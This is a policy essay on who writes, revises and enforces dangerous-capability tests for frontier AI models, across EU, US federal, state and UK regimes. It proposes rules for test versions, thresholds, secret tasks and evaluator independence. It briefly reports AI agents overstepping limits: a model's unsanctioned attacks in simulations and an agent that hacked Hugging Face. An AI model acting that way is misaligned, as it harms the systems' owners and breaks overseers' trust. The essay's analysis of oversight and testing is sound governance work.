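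The AI Office could reduce that dependence by publishing dated guidance on which tests and elicitation methods it currently accepts as state of the art. The code already requires signatories to interpret the chapter in line with the office's guidance on the Act. Developers could still use better methods, and outsiders would know the minimum that applied when a model was released. The dated editions would in effect be version numbers controlled by the regulator, which would need enough specialists to notice when an edition had gone out of date.

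## The White House Accord and American audit laws

The EU can fine the developer of an advanced AI model or have the model withdrawn, but the US federal government relies mainly on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Donald Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI of every kind. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that bind large developers, but these also leave most choices about testing to the developers.

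### What the six companies promised

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces or paraphrases most of the two-page Accord, which describes four layers of controls and audits. First, each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This covers cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and the company must also ensure that its models don't break into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and oversees the fixes.

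The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration on December 3. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
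| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have independent directors meet and check that the company is complying |

Oddly, each company hires its auditor a month before the company has to have minimum standards, so the company and auditor may agree on the audit's scope before anyone knows what the auditor will be checking. The auditor has no deadline for finishing, and the companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting.

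The companies made these commitments to the Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. It also told developers to report incidents, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

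### Who writes the standards, and what happens if a company fails

Under the Accord, the signatories themselves meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices as models improve. The published text gives no government body, independent scientist or smaller developer a role in this work. 3GPP's members also write the specifications they follow, but 3GPP limits each corporate group's votes and publicly records every proposed change. The Accord sets out no comparable procedure.

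Six companies with good engineers and direct knowledge of their own incidents could write a useful standard faster than a committee of hundreds, but they could also agree on a lenient one.

The Accord covers dangerous capabilities only in general terms. A company could hardly monitor a model's ability to help with biological weapons without testing it, so the first layer implies some kind of capability test. But the Accord specifies no tasks, threshold or elicitation rules, and it doesn't commit a company to withholding a model that does too well on a test.

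The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". The company designed the controls, so it also decided what they were intended to do. An auditor can confirm that a test ran as planned even if the plan was too weak to detect a dangerous model.

The Accord contains no penalty for failure. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump called it morally binding. He also said that the companies would be "policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026). The companies have a reason to expose their rivals, but they can't easily see how those rivals test unreleased models. A company that complained about a rival's weak tests would also invite questions about its own.

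Some signatories seem to regard the Accord as a first step. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into law. On the day he signed, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The deadlines at least make some failures easy to see. Journalists can check in January whether all six companies have hired an auditor, though judging the quality of the audit will be much harder.

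### A federal framework that outsiders can't read

The administration has a separate voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models, which supports an executive order of June 2. In August it met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies to discuss how the government would deal with such models. The administration kept the resulting rulebook private, and smaller AI developers were unhappy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). On September 9 a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework and develop it openly, in a letter posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

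Test questions may need to stay secret, but the government could publish who chooses them, how many attempts a model gets and when the test is due for revision. If only the leading companies know these rules, they can prepare for a test that smaller rivals can't read about, and outsiders can't tell whether a later version is weaker than the first.

### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act. Each company must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company sets its thresholds, assesses its models against them and uses outside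 assessors. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

SB 53 doesn't specify any tests or thresholds, and it lets each company revise its own. A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification, so the public may learn about a weaker test only after the company has started using it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology will recommend each year whether to change the definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers. Only the legislature can make those changes, and nobody in the state government has the job of revising the tests.

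The law also requires companies to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The Accord's signatories have agreed to write best practices together, so they could draft a document in private and then cite it as industry consensus in the frameworks they publish in California.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish safety frameworks. The Paypers, a trade publication, reported in November 2026 that developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident and will face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. New York has also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee these developers and report on them every year. A permanent office could notice that companies' tests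 had gone out of date if its staff understood them.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside checks. Its law, SB 315, takes effect at the start of 2027 and requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law of its kind. Annual audits suit financial accounts, but an AI developer may release and replace several models between audits.

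### When a company's own document is the yardstick

A financial auditor checks a company's accounts against accounting rules that the company didn't write. Under a law like California's, the main document an auditor could use is the framework that the AI developer wrote itself. A compliance audit would show whether the developer had kept its promises, but not whether those promises were adequate.

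The earlier hypothetical hacking test, with 100 tasks and a threshold of 60, shows how this can reward the wrong company. Company A promises ten attempts at each task but mistakenly gives its model only nine attempts at five of the tasks. Company B promises one attempt at each task and keeps its promise.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts promised per task | 10 | 1 |
| Attempts allowed | 995 of 1,000 | 100 of 100 |
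| Kept its own promise | No | Yes |
| Likely to detect a model that succeeds only occasionally | Yes | No |

An auditor who checked only compliance would find fault with Company A and approve Company B. Company A could fix this by improving its procedures, promising less, or replacing the number with a phrase such as "a suitable number of attempts", which almost any test would satisfy. Since California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, precise commitments carry more legal risk than vague ones.

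Compliance audits still have some value. Anthropic failed to notice an eleven-month gap in the programs that block dangerous requests, and an outside auditor might have found it sooner. A company is also less likely to quietly skip a test it has promised to run if someone will check the records.

Specialists in AI auditing have proposed four AI Assurance Levels to make the limits of an audit clearer. The levels range from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The specialists recommend the first level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They also want auditors to examine a company's security, its internal use of models and the way it makes safety decisions, as well as individual models.

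A scale like this would show a regulator how much evidence supports an auditor's conclusion, but not which capabilities are too dangerous. An auditor could have excellent access to a company's systems and still be checking them against a threshold that the company had set too high.

### The case for letting companies write the rules

The best defense of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by lead writer Scott Singer, Ziosi, and eleven others. It argues that a state that writes detailed rules now may lock in ineffective ones because AI changes so fast, but that people may suffer serious harm while it waits for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence by letting companies design their own safeguards, requiring them to disclose what they do, and giving public bodies ways to verify their claims.

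This is a good argument against putting particular tests into law. Lawmakers would struggle to keep up with a test's developers, let alone with the models.

But flexible rules work only if the state can check how companies use them, which is hard if it lets companies choose their tests and has few people who can judge those choices. Ziosi and her coauthors accept that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how much detail frameworks should contain as an important choice that California still has to make. If the state asks for specific numbers, such as attempts per task and computing budgets, it can reduce the advantage of being vague without choosing the tests itself.

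The Carnegie report lists its contributors' job changes. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its authors, has since moved from Carnegie to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who served on its advisory group, has moved to OpenAI. Another author, Michael Chen, now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves show that companies and governments are hiring from the same small pool of experts, though not that anyone's employment plans affected the report.

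### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Outside evaluators can make up for some of the weaknesses in company-written rules, but they can also give developers a way to control the testing. A developer that can choose a lenient evaluator doesn't need to change the test. It may also influence an evaluator through payment, access to the model and control over what the evaluator publishes.

In *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Avani Desai (2026) complains that the Accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells AI audits. Without these definitions, two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. She gives the example of a firm that helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. A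 narrow audit can also mislead customers who take a favorable result as approval of the whole system.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their commercial relationships and independent reviews of their work, and she suggests accreditation where appropriate. Her firm, Schellman, already provides accredited AI audits, so it would benefit from such rules. But the gap she identifies is visible in the text of the Accord. She also makes the useful point that smaller developers must be able to afford the process.

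A second professional auditor calls for similar rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would protect careful auditors from competitors who undercut them by doing less. This auditor has the same commercial interest as the first, but standards can fall without any corruption, because the cheaper firm wins the contract if customers can't tell a thorough audit from a superficial one.

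### The Evaluator Forum's conditions

The most detailed recent proposal on independence is AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 18 with more than 100 signatories. It followed calls by the heads of several AI companies to embed outside evaluators, meaning that the evaluators would work inside the companies. The signatories set five conditions:

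1. Developers don't own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it and don't tie its pay to its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. Each developer admits several evaluation organizations with different expertise and lets them make their disagreements known.
3. Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. Developers may redact material only through a time-limited process and only for certain reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
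4. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators, for instance through lawsuits, and evaluators can count on their funding even if their findings are unwelcome.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

The fourth condition addresses a problem that the first leaves unsolved. Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from a developer. The contract doesn't mention the results, but the developer renews it 90% of the time after a favorable report and only 50% of the time after an unfavorable one. An unfavorable report then lowers the evaluator's expected income for the following year by $800,000. A multiyear contract would delay this loss, and funding from someone other than the developer would remove it.

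The third condition would rule out the kind of power Anthropic had to veto METR's October review of the company's estimate of misalignment risk. But it might not have stopped Anthropic from removing evidence from METR's other report, on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, because Anthropic could probably have described that evidence as intellectual property.

The five conditions leave the choice of evaluator to the developer, so a company could meet all of them and still prefer organizations whose methods it finds comfortable. Admitting several evaluators makes this harder, because one may find what the others missed and can now tell the public about the disagreement.

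Some signatories run AI evaluation organizations, which could gain work and influence if companies adopted the conditions. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, have less obvious commercial reasons to sign. The AI Evaluator Forum describes the five conditions as incomplete and wants such rules to be standardized and enforceable. It points to an existing set of terms, the AEF-1 standard, which METR is among the first organizations to use.

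### Testing a model without showing the developer the questions

An outside evaluator normally tests a company's model by sending prompts through the company's own systems, so the company can read them. It could then train its next model on the questions or recognize them when the evaluator returns. The evaluator would then have to replace the test even if it wasn't saturated. The company could instead give the evaluator the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine how the model behaves, but developers almost never do this because someone could steal them.

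The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tried a way around the problem in an evaluation of Google's Gemini, according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google didn't see the prompts, and the evaluators didn't receive the weights. The two sides agreed on which parts of the code could be hidden and used hardware attestation, in which a chip produces cryptographic evidence of the software running on it. Andrew Trask of OpenMined and his coauthors published the technical details in August.

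This could make a secret test last longer and need less frequent revision. However, the evaluators still had to trust Google at some points, and the pilot could not verify everything. The method also does not stop a model from recognizing a test by its questions. Its main value is showing that developers' fear of theft and evaluators' fear of leaks need not prevent serious outside testing.

### Government evaluators

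A public institute doesn't have to depend on developers for money. In the United States the main one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. It was the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. The center works on voluntary standards and tests models for national security risks, largely by agreement with the developers.

In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analyzed a proposed framework that would require CAISI to evaluate each advanced model before release. CAISI couldn't block a release under the proposal, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up, so a shortage of staff could weaken even a mandatory test.

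Suppose five developers each release a new model every two months, which makes 30 models a year. A team that works 250 days a year and needs 20 working days per model can test 12 or 13 of them. Two teams can test 25, so the other five go on sale without a finished evaluation. A developer could improve its chances of avoiding the test by releasing a model when its competitors do.

The proposal also assumed that the country would build a new industry of private assessors. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that, with only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent. This seems right for tests that involve weapons, since officials may already have classified knowledge that private firms lack. But a single public tester could come under political pressure, and developers would have no alternative if it made a mistake.

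The think tank IFP recommends that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and let it advise both senior officials and AI companies directly. The money would reduce CAISI's dependence on developers' expertise. But if the center advises companies, it could end up testing safeguards that it helped design. Desai describes the same conflict for private firms. Separate teams for advice and testing would reduce it.

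Three proposals in Congress would give the government more control, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in Transformer in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards on which the regulator could base its evaluations. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which would give the regulator great power through its choice of tests. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. All three would shift control over tests from developers toward a public body, and their success would depend on whether that body could revise the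 tests without waiting for Congress.

Britain has taken a more cooperative approach. In October 2026 UK AISI set out a plan to develop good testing practice with developers without making it mandatory. This lets government specialists learn from the people who built the models and change a method as soon as they find a better one. Developers may also share more with the institute because it can't fine them.

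The disadvantage of voluntary cooperation is that a developer can end it. An institute that relies on invitations therefore has a reason to avoid methods that companies strongly dislike, even if nobody asks it to. UK AISI has nevertheless published unwelcome findings, including GPT-6 Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations. A legal right to test each new model would let it keep learning from developers' engineers without worrying that an unfavorable result would end its access.

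## A release process for dangerous-capability tests, worked through

Even a government institute with a legal right to test every new model would have to decide when to change its tests and whom to involve. The table compares how nine regimes have handled these decisions.

| Regime | Who writes the rules or test | Who has to meet them | What triggers a revision | How a version ends | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
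| 3GPP | Member companies | Mostly the same companies | Scheduled releases, 18 to 24 months apart | Members close or withdraw it | Members, mainly in staff time |
| Euro NCAP | Public bodies, motoring clubs, insurers, test laboratories | Carmakers | A three-year timetable | Each rating expires after about six to nine years | Members, governments and whoever nominates a car |
| EU emissions test (NEDC) | The EU and national governments | Carmakers | No timetable | The EU replaced it after about 25 years | Carmakers |
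| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators | AI developers, including OpenAI | Faults that users find | Users stop reporting scores | Whoever runs it |
| Chatbot Arena | Arena, with questions from visitors | AI developers | New questions every day; Arena changes the rules when it chooses | Arena retires models, not versions | Investors and customers, including developers |
| AILuminate | A consortium that includes developers | AI developers | The consortium's decision | A new version replaces it | Member companies |
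| Safety frameworks | Each developer | The same developer | The developer's decision | A new version replaces it, sometimes without notice | The developer |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts wrote the code; developers choose the tests | Developers that signed | A review at least every two years | The tests have no shared versions | Mostly developers |
| White House Accord | The six signatories | The six signatories | Regular meetings | No stated procedure | The signatories |

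Only Euro NCAP has both a fixed timetable and a threshold-setting group that excludes the firms it tests. It can have both partly because it sells no cars and doesn't need carmakers' consent.

### Where the comparison with 3GPP breaks down

3GPP's members need its specifications to work. If a specification is faulty, phones fail to connect and the companies that wrote it lose sales. Network operators attend the same meetings as their suppliers and can object to a proposal that would leave them with expensive or unreliable equipment.

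An AI developer gains from a weak dangerous-capability test because it can release its model sooner and spend less on safeguards. A weak biology test gives a dangerous model the same low score as a harmless one, and the mistake may come to light only after an attack. Developers share this interest in weak tests, so their rivalry doesn't protect the test the way it protects a phone standard.

Developers do have some reason to want tests that reveal problems early. OpenAI had to slow its own work after its agent hacked Hugging Face, and an attack that used one company's model could bring stricter laws for all of them. But these harms are uncertain and fall partly on other people, whereas a delayed launch costs the developer money immediately.

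Insurers could take over some of the operators' role. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require their AI suppliers to have explicit insurance for AI-related risks. An insurer that would have to pay for an attack would lose money if the test were weak. Insurers would probably not cover the largest catastrophes, so a public body would still have to look after the tests for those.

3GPP's record-keeping is still worth copying, including its numbered releases, its change requests that name the proposer, and its separate statuses for frozen, closed and withdrawn texts. But its practice of making decisions by consensus among the companies that must comply is not worth copying.

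### Existing proposals and the gaps between them

Several researchers have already designed parts of a release process. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes an EU taskforce of vetted independent researchers to maintain standards for testing general-purpose AI (GPAI). The taskforce would update these standards about every 12 months, or sooner after a serious warning. It would also approve outside evaluators and audit developers' tests. In one version of the plan, it would belong to the AI Act's scientific panel, whose members must be independent of industry, and developers' experts would advise it without joining.

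San Joaquin and colleagues provide a procedure for retiring benchmarks, and *Frontier AI Auditing* explains when audit findings should lapse. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) argues for keeping tests secret from developers. The table combines these ideas with inferences from the other regimes.

| Decision | Possible rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Independent experts, with developers advising | Paskov and colleagues |
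| New tasks | Every six months | Inference from the pace of AI progress |
| Stricter or looser thresholds | Once a year, as a separate decision | Inference |
| Emergencies | Immediate changes that can only tighten the test | Alerts from Paskov and colleagues; the limit is an inference |
| Change of version | The same models take both versions | Inference from the EU emissions tests |
| Retirement | Published reasons and a right of appeal | San Joaquin and colleagues |
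| After retirement | The developer must show that a strong model is safe | Inference |
| Updated models | A material change requires the current version | *Frontier AI Auditing*, extended by inference |
| Secret tasks | Someone other than a developer holds them | *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* |

### Setting the clock

METR tracks AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows 2^(18/4), or about 23-fold, in an 18-month cycle like 3GPP's, and about 2.8-fold in six months.

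Four months is close to METR's estimates. METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January and put the doubling time for models released since 2023 at 131 days, compared with 165 days on the older tasks. For models released since 2024, the revised tasks gave 89 days.

| Doubling time | Where the figure comes from | Growth in 6 months | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 days | Old tasks, models since 2023 | 2.2-fold | 10-fold |
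| 131 days | Revised tasks, models since 2023 | 2.6-fold | 18-fold |
| 4 months | Round figure | 2.8-fold | 23-fold |
| 89 days | Revised tasks, models since 2024 | 4.2-fold | 73-fold |

METR updated its measurements again in November, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially and gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier chart.

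A 23-fold increase in task length doesn't make a model 23 times as dangerous. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most real work. Equal multiples also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

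METR's doubling time is more reliable than its time horizons for individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's figures are therefore safer for deciding how often to revise a test than for deciding whether a particular model has crossed a threshold.

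Naam (2026) thinks real ability is growing much more slowly than such charts imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If planning an attack is as messy as research inside a company, a six-month cycle may be more cautious than necessary, which is the better way to err when testing for catastrophic risks.

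A short cycle also makes the tests easier to write. Suppose the best models can handle 8-hour tasks when a test comes out, and the doubling time is four months. To stay useful for six months, the test needs tasks that take people about 23 hours. To last 18 months, it needs tasks of about 181 hours, or four and a half working weeks. Paying experts to attempt such tasks is expensive. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more in its January set.

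Keeping to a six-month cycle would still be hard. METR took about ten months to move from its first set of tasks to its second, and another ten to reach the November update. On May 8, little more than three months after the January revision, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. AI can't yet do much of this work. In the November study, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. A six-month cycle would therefore need more human experts than METR has been able to assign to the job.

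### Separate clocks for tasks and thresholds

Tasks go out of date because models improve. The amount of harm society is willing to risk doesn't change every six months, so the strictness of a threshold shouldn't change with every new set of tasks. When the tasks and the threshold's strictness change together, nobody can tell whether a model passed because it is weak or because the threshold is looser.

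Each six-month release would therefore convert the existing threshold to the new scale without changing how strict it is. Once a year, between releases, the body could make the threshold stricter or looser, with a published reason and a record of who asked for the change. New evidence might justify either: a laboratory trial could show that novices gain nothing from a model that scores 60, or that they gain a great deal from one that scores 45.

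*Frontier AI Auditing* applies the same principle to audits. It recommends checking things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year; reviewing releases and incidents as they happen; and monitoring the fastest-changing behavior continuously.

Some problems can't wait for the next release. Someone may leak the secret tasks, an evaluator may find that a scoring program marks wrong answers as correct, or a model may do far better than anyone predicted. The body should be able to change the test at once when this happens, but only to make it stricter or to stop counting low scores from it. The change should lapse at the next regular release unless members confirm it.

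Leaked answers can make a harmless model look dangerous, and under the one-way rule its developer might then have to keep unnecessary safeguards for months or win an appeal. But if urgent loosening were allowed, developers would have the strongest reason to demand it just before a launch, when the body would have the least time to check their evidence.

### Changing versions without moving the threshold

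Suppose four reference models take both the old and the new version of a test during an overlap period. The old threshold is 60.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 12 |
| Model B | 45 | 24 |
| Model C | 60 | 36 |
| Model D | 75 | 48 |

The conversion is new score = 0.8 × old score − 12. A 15-point difference on the old test therefore corresponds to a 12-point difference on the new one, and the old threshold of 60 becomes 36.

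Now suppose the body sets the new threshold at 50. A score of 50 on the new test corresponds to (50 + 12) / 0.8 = 77.5 on the old one, so the body has loosened the rule by 17.5 points on the old scale. Anyone who compared only the two thresholds would think the rule had become stricter, because 50 is lower than 60. But a model that would have scored 70 on the old test, ten points over the old threshold, scores 44 on the new one and passes. The EU's replacement of the NEDC raised the same problem with emissions limits.

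To prevent this, the body should publish the converted threshold and the reference models' scores on both versions, so that anyone can repeat the calculation. During the overlap, a model that crosses the threshold on either version should count as having crossed it.

METR's January revision changed its estimates unevenly across models. On the new tasks, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's rose by 11%. A body that had converted a threshold using only the older models would have gotten it badly wrong for the newer ones. The reference models therefore need to include some near the threshold and some as strong as the models that will soon take the test. In the invented example, 77.5 is above the strongest reference model's score, so it is correct only if the straight line continues beyond that score.

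Old models also become unavailable. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured with the original tasks. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, some would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets them use tools, and some had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. A regulator could require developers to keep a few reference models available to testers and store some open-weight models itself.

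Whoever runs the reference models can influence the result. If they give Model C extra attempts on the new test and its score rises from 36 to 44, the converted threshold also rises to 44, which corresponds to 70 on the old scale. Carmakers had a similar opportunity when they tested their own cars during the EU's changeover. The body should run the reference models itself, with the same tools and number of attempts on both versions of the test.

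METR also changed its testing software in January. To check the effect of this change separately, it ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software. Without this check, METR might have attributed the difference to the new tasks.

Time limits the number of reference models. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If scores on the old test already exist, a single team would need four to eight weeks to run four models on the new one, which is up to a third of a six-month cycle.

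A threshold can't be converted between tests that measure different things, however much overlap there is. If the old version consists of questions about viruses and in the new one volunteers grow a harmless virus, a model's two scores may be only weakly related. The body would then have to set a new threshold from evidence about harm. Even a good conversion carries over any mistake in the original threshold.

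### What a developer must prove after a test retires

A saturated test can't clear any of the leading models, because they all score high on it.

Their developers may then argue that the test is obsolete and that high scores on it should no longer count against their models. They are right that a high score on an easy test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, but dismissing the score leaves no evidence that the model is safe.

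Measurements become imprecise before a test is fully saturated. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the set of tasks was nearly saturated. If a standard had set its threshold at 24 hours, the best estimate would have been half the threshold, but the top of the interval would have been nearly three times the threshold. A release process should therefore compare the top of the interval with the threshold, because otherwise a developer could benefit from an imprecise test.

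Until a replacement exists, the developer should have to show by other means that its model is below the threshold, such as a laboratory trial, tests by outside specialists or a detailed comparison with a model that has already passed a suitable test. Otherwise, it should have to apply the safeguards required above the threshold. Anthropic already relies on safeguards in this way at its lower biological threshold.

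*Frontier AI Auditing* would let auditors draw unfavorable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer after a test retires goes further, because the developer has done nothing wrong. This is justified because the developer can postpone a launch while it gathers evidence, but other people have no say in whether it releases the model.

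The rule also gives developers a reason to help finish the new test, because a strong model needs costly safeguards until the test appears. If old low scores remained valid in the meantime, a company would benefit from slowing the test down. Developers might still push for a quick, easy replacement, so they shouldn't vote on it.

Weaker models wouldn't face this burden. If the leading models score 95 on a retired test and a small company's model scores 20, the low score is still good evidence about that model, provided that evaluators got it to perform at its best. The body should therefore close most saturated tests rather than withdraw them, so that evaluators can still use them to screen weaker models and interpret earlier results. It should withdraw a test if its answers have leaked or its scoring is wrong.

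The retirement procedure that San Joaquin and colleagues proposed would need one change, because the notice periods in their invented examples, three and six months, are too long for a dangerous-capability test. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubled every four months, it would grow 2.8-fold during a six-month notice period. A better rule would retire the test at once for unreleased models and give developers a fixed period to retest models already in use. The body's decision would stand during an appeal, which would have a deadline of perhaps 30 days.

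### Which version applies to an updated model

Developers who know when a new version will arrive have a reason to release models just before it. Some carmakers seem to have done this with new cars before Euro NCAP's 2026 tests. The version in force on the day a model is released should therefore apply, regardless of when the developer began testing. A developer partway through testing at the changeover could finish on the old version if it also tested the model on a shorter set of tasks from the new one.

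Developers also keep changing models after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that an audit's findings lapse when the company makes a material change, but notes that people don't yet agree on how large a change in capability should count. Whatever the limit, evaluators should measure the change from the last fully tested model. Suppose a gain of up to 3 points counts as minor, and a model with a score of 52 receives five updates worth 2 points each. No single update is material, but the model now scores 62 and has crossed a threshold of 60. An evaluator measuring from the original 52 would have run a full test after the second update, when the total gain reached 4 points.

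### Who votes

Suppose the body that approves new versions has 20 seats and copies 3GPP's rule that a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast. If everyone votes, six developers voting together can block any change, because the other 14 members make up only 70% of the vote. Five developers are too few to block a change, because the other 15 members make up 75%.

| Developers against | Others in favor | Share in favor | Result |
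|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 14 | 70.0% | Blocked |
| 5 | 15 | 75.0% | Passes |
| 5 | 12 (three absent) | 70.6% | Blocked |
| 4 | 10 (six absent) | 71.4% | Passes |
| 4 | 9 (seven absent) | 69.2% | Blocked |

If three other members are absent, five developers can veto a revision. The White House Accord has six signatories, and if each had a seat on a 20-seat body, they could together block any revision. 3GPP's caps on corporate groups wouldn't prevent this, because the six signatories are separate companies.

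The safest arrangement gives developers no votes on tasks, thresholds or retirement. They could submit change requests, comment on drafts and point out errors, and the body would have to answer them in public. This is close to what Paskov and colleagues proposed and to how Euro NCAP works. If a government decides that developers must have seats, it should limit them to a combined four of the 20. Counting absences as votes against a change would make blocking easier, so the body should also let members send substitutes.

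Outsiders can attend regularly only if someone pays for their time. A university biosecurity researcher can't spend several weeks unpaid on every release, while a developer can assign a paid employee. Assuming $300,000 a year per full-time seat, ten seats would cost $3 million a year. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that one audit at its higher levels would cost several million dollars a year. The money should come from a public budget or a compulsory levy on developers, so that no company decides whose seat to renew.

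Some of these seats should go to people who don't usually work with the AI industry, such as public health officials and those who defend hospitals and power grids from hackers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that outside evaluators are more diverse than developers' staff, who often differ greatly from the people AI harms most.

Conflict-of-interest rules have to cover more than current employment. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends mandatory disclosure of financial relationships and a waiting period for people who move between AI companies and audit work in either direction. The body should also bar members from owning shares in companies whose models it tests. This matters more since Anthropic's stock market listing, because a member could now profit from a lenient threshold without working for a developer.

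Strict rules would exclude some of the best-qualified people. Paskov and colleagues warn that limits on hiring researchers with industry ties could make it harder to recruit enough talent. A compromise would let recent industry employees write and review tasks but make them wait a year or two before voting on thresholds.

### Who holds the secret tasks

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* argues that developers are less likely to train for a test that is kept secret from them, and that an independent organization can more easily keep it secret. The body could publish the elicitation rules, the scoring method and some harmless sample tasks, while a government institute or independent laboratory holds the rest. A public institute whose staff have security clearances would probably have to hold the weapons tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites an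 argument that evaluators of this kind should test for critical risks.

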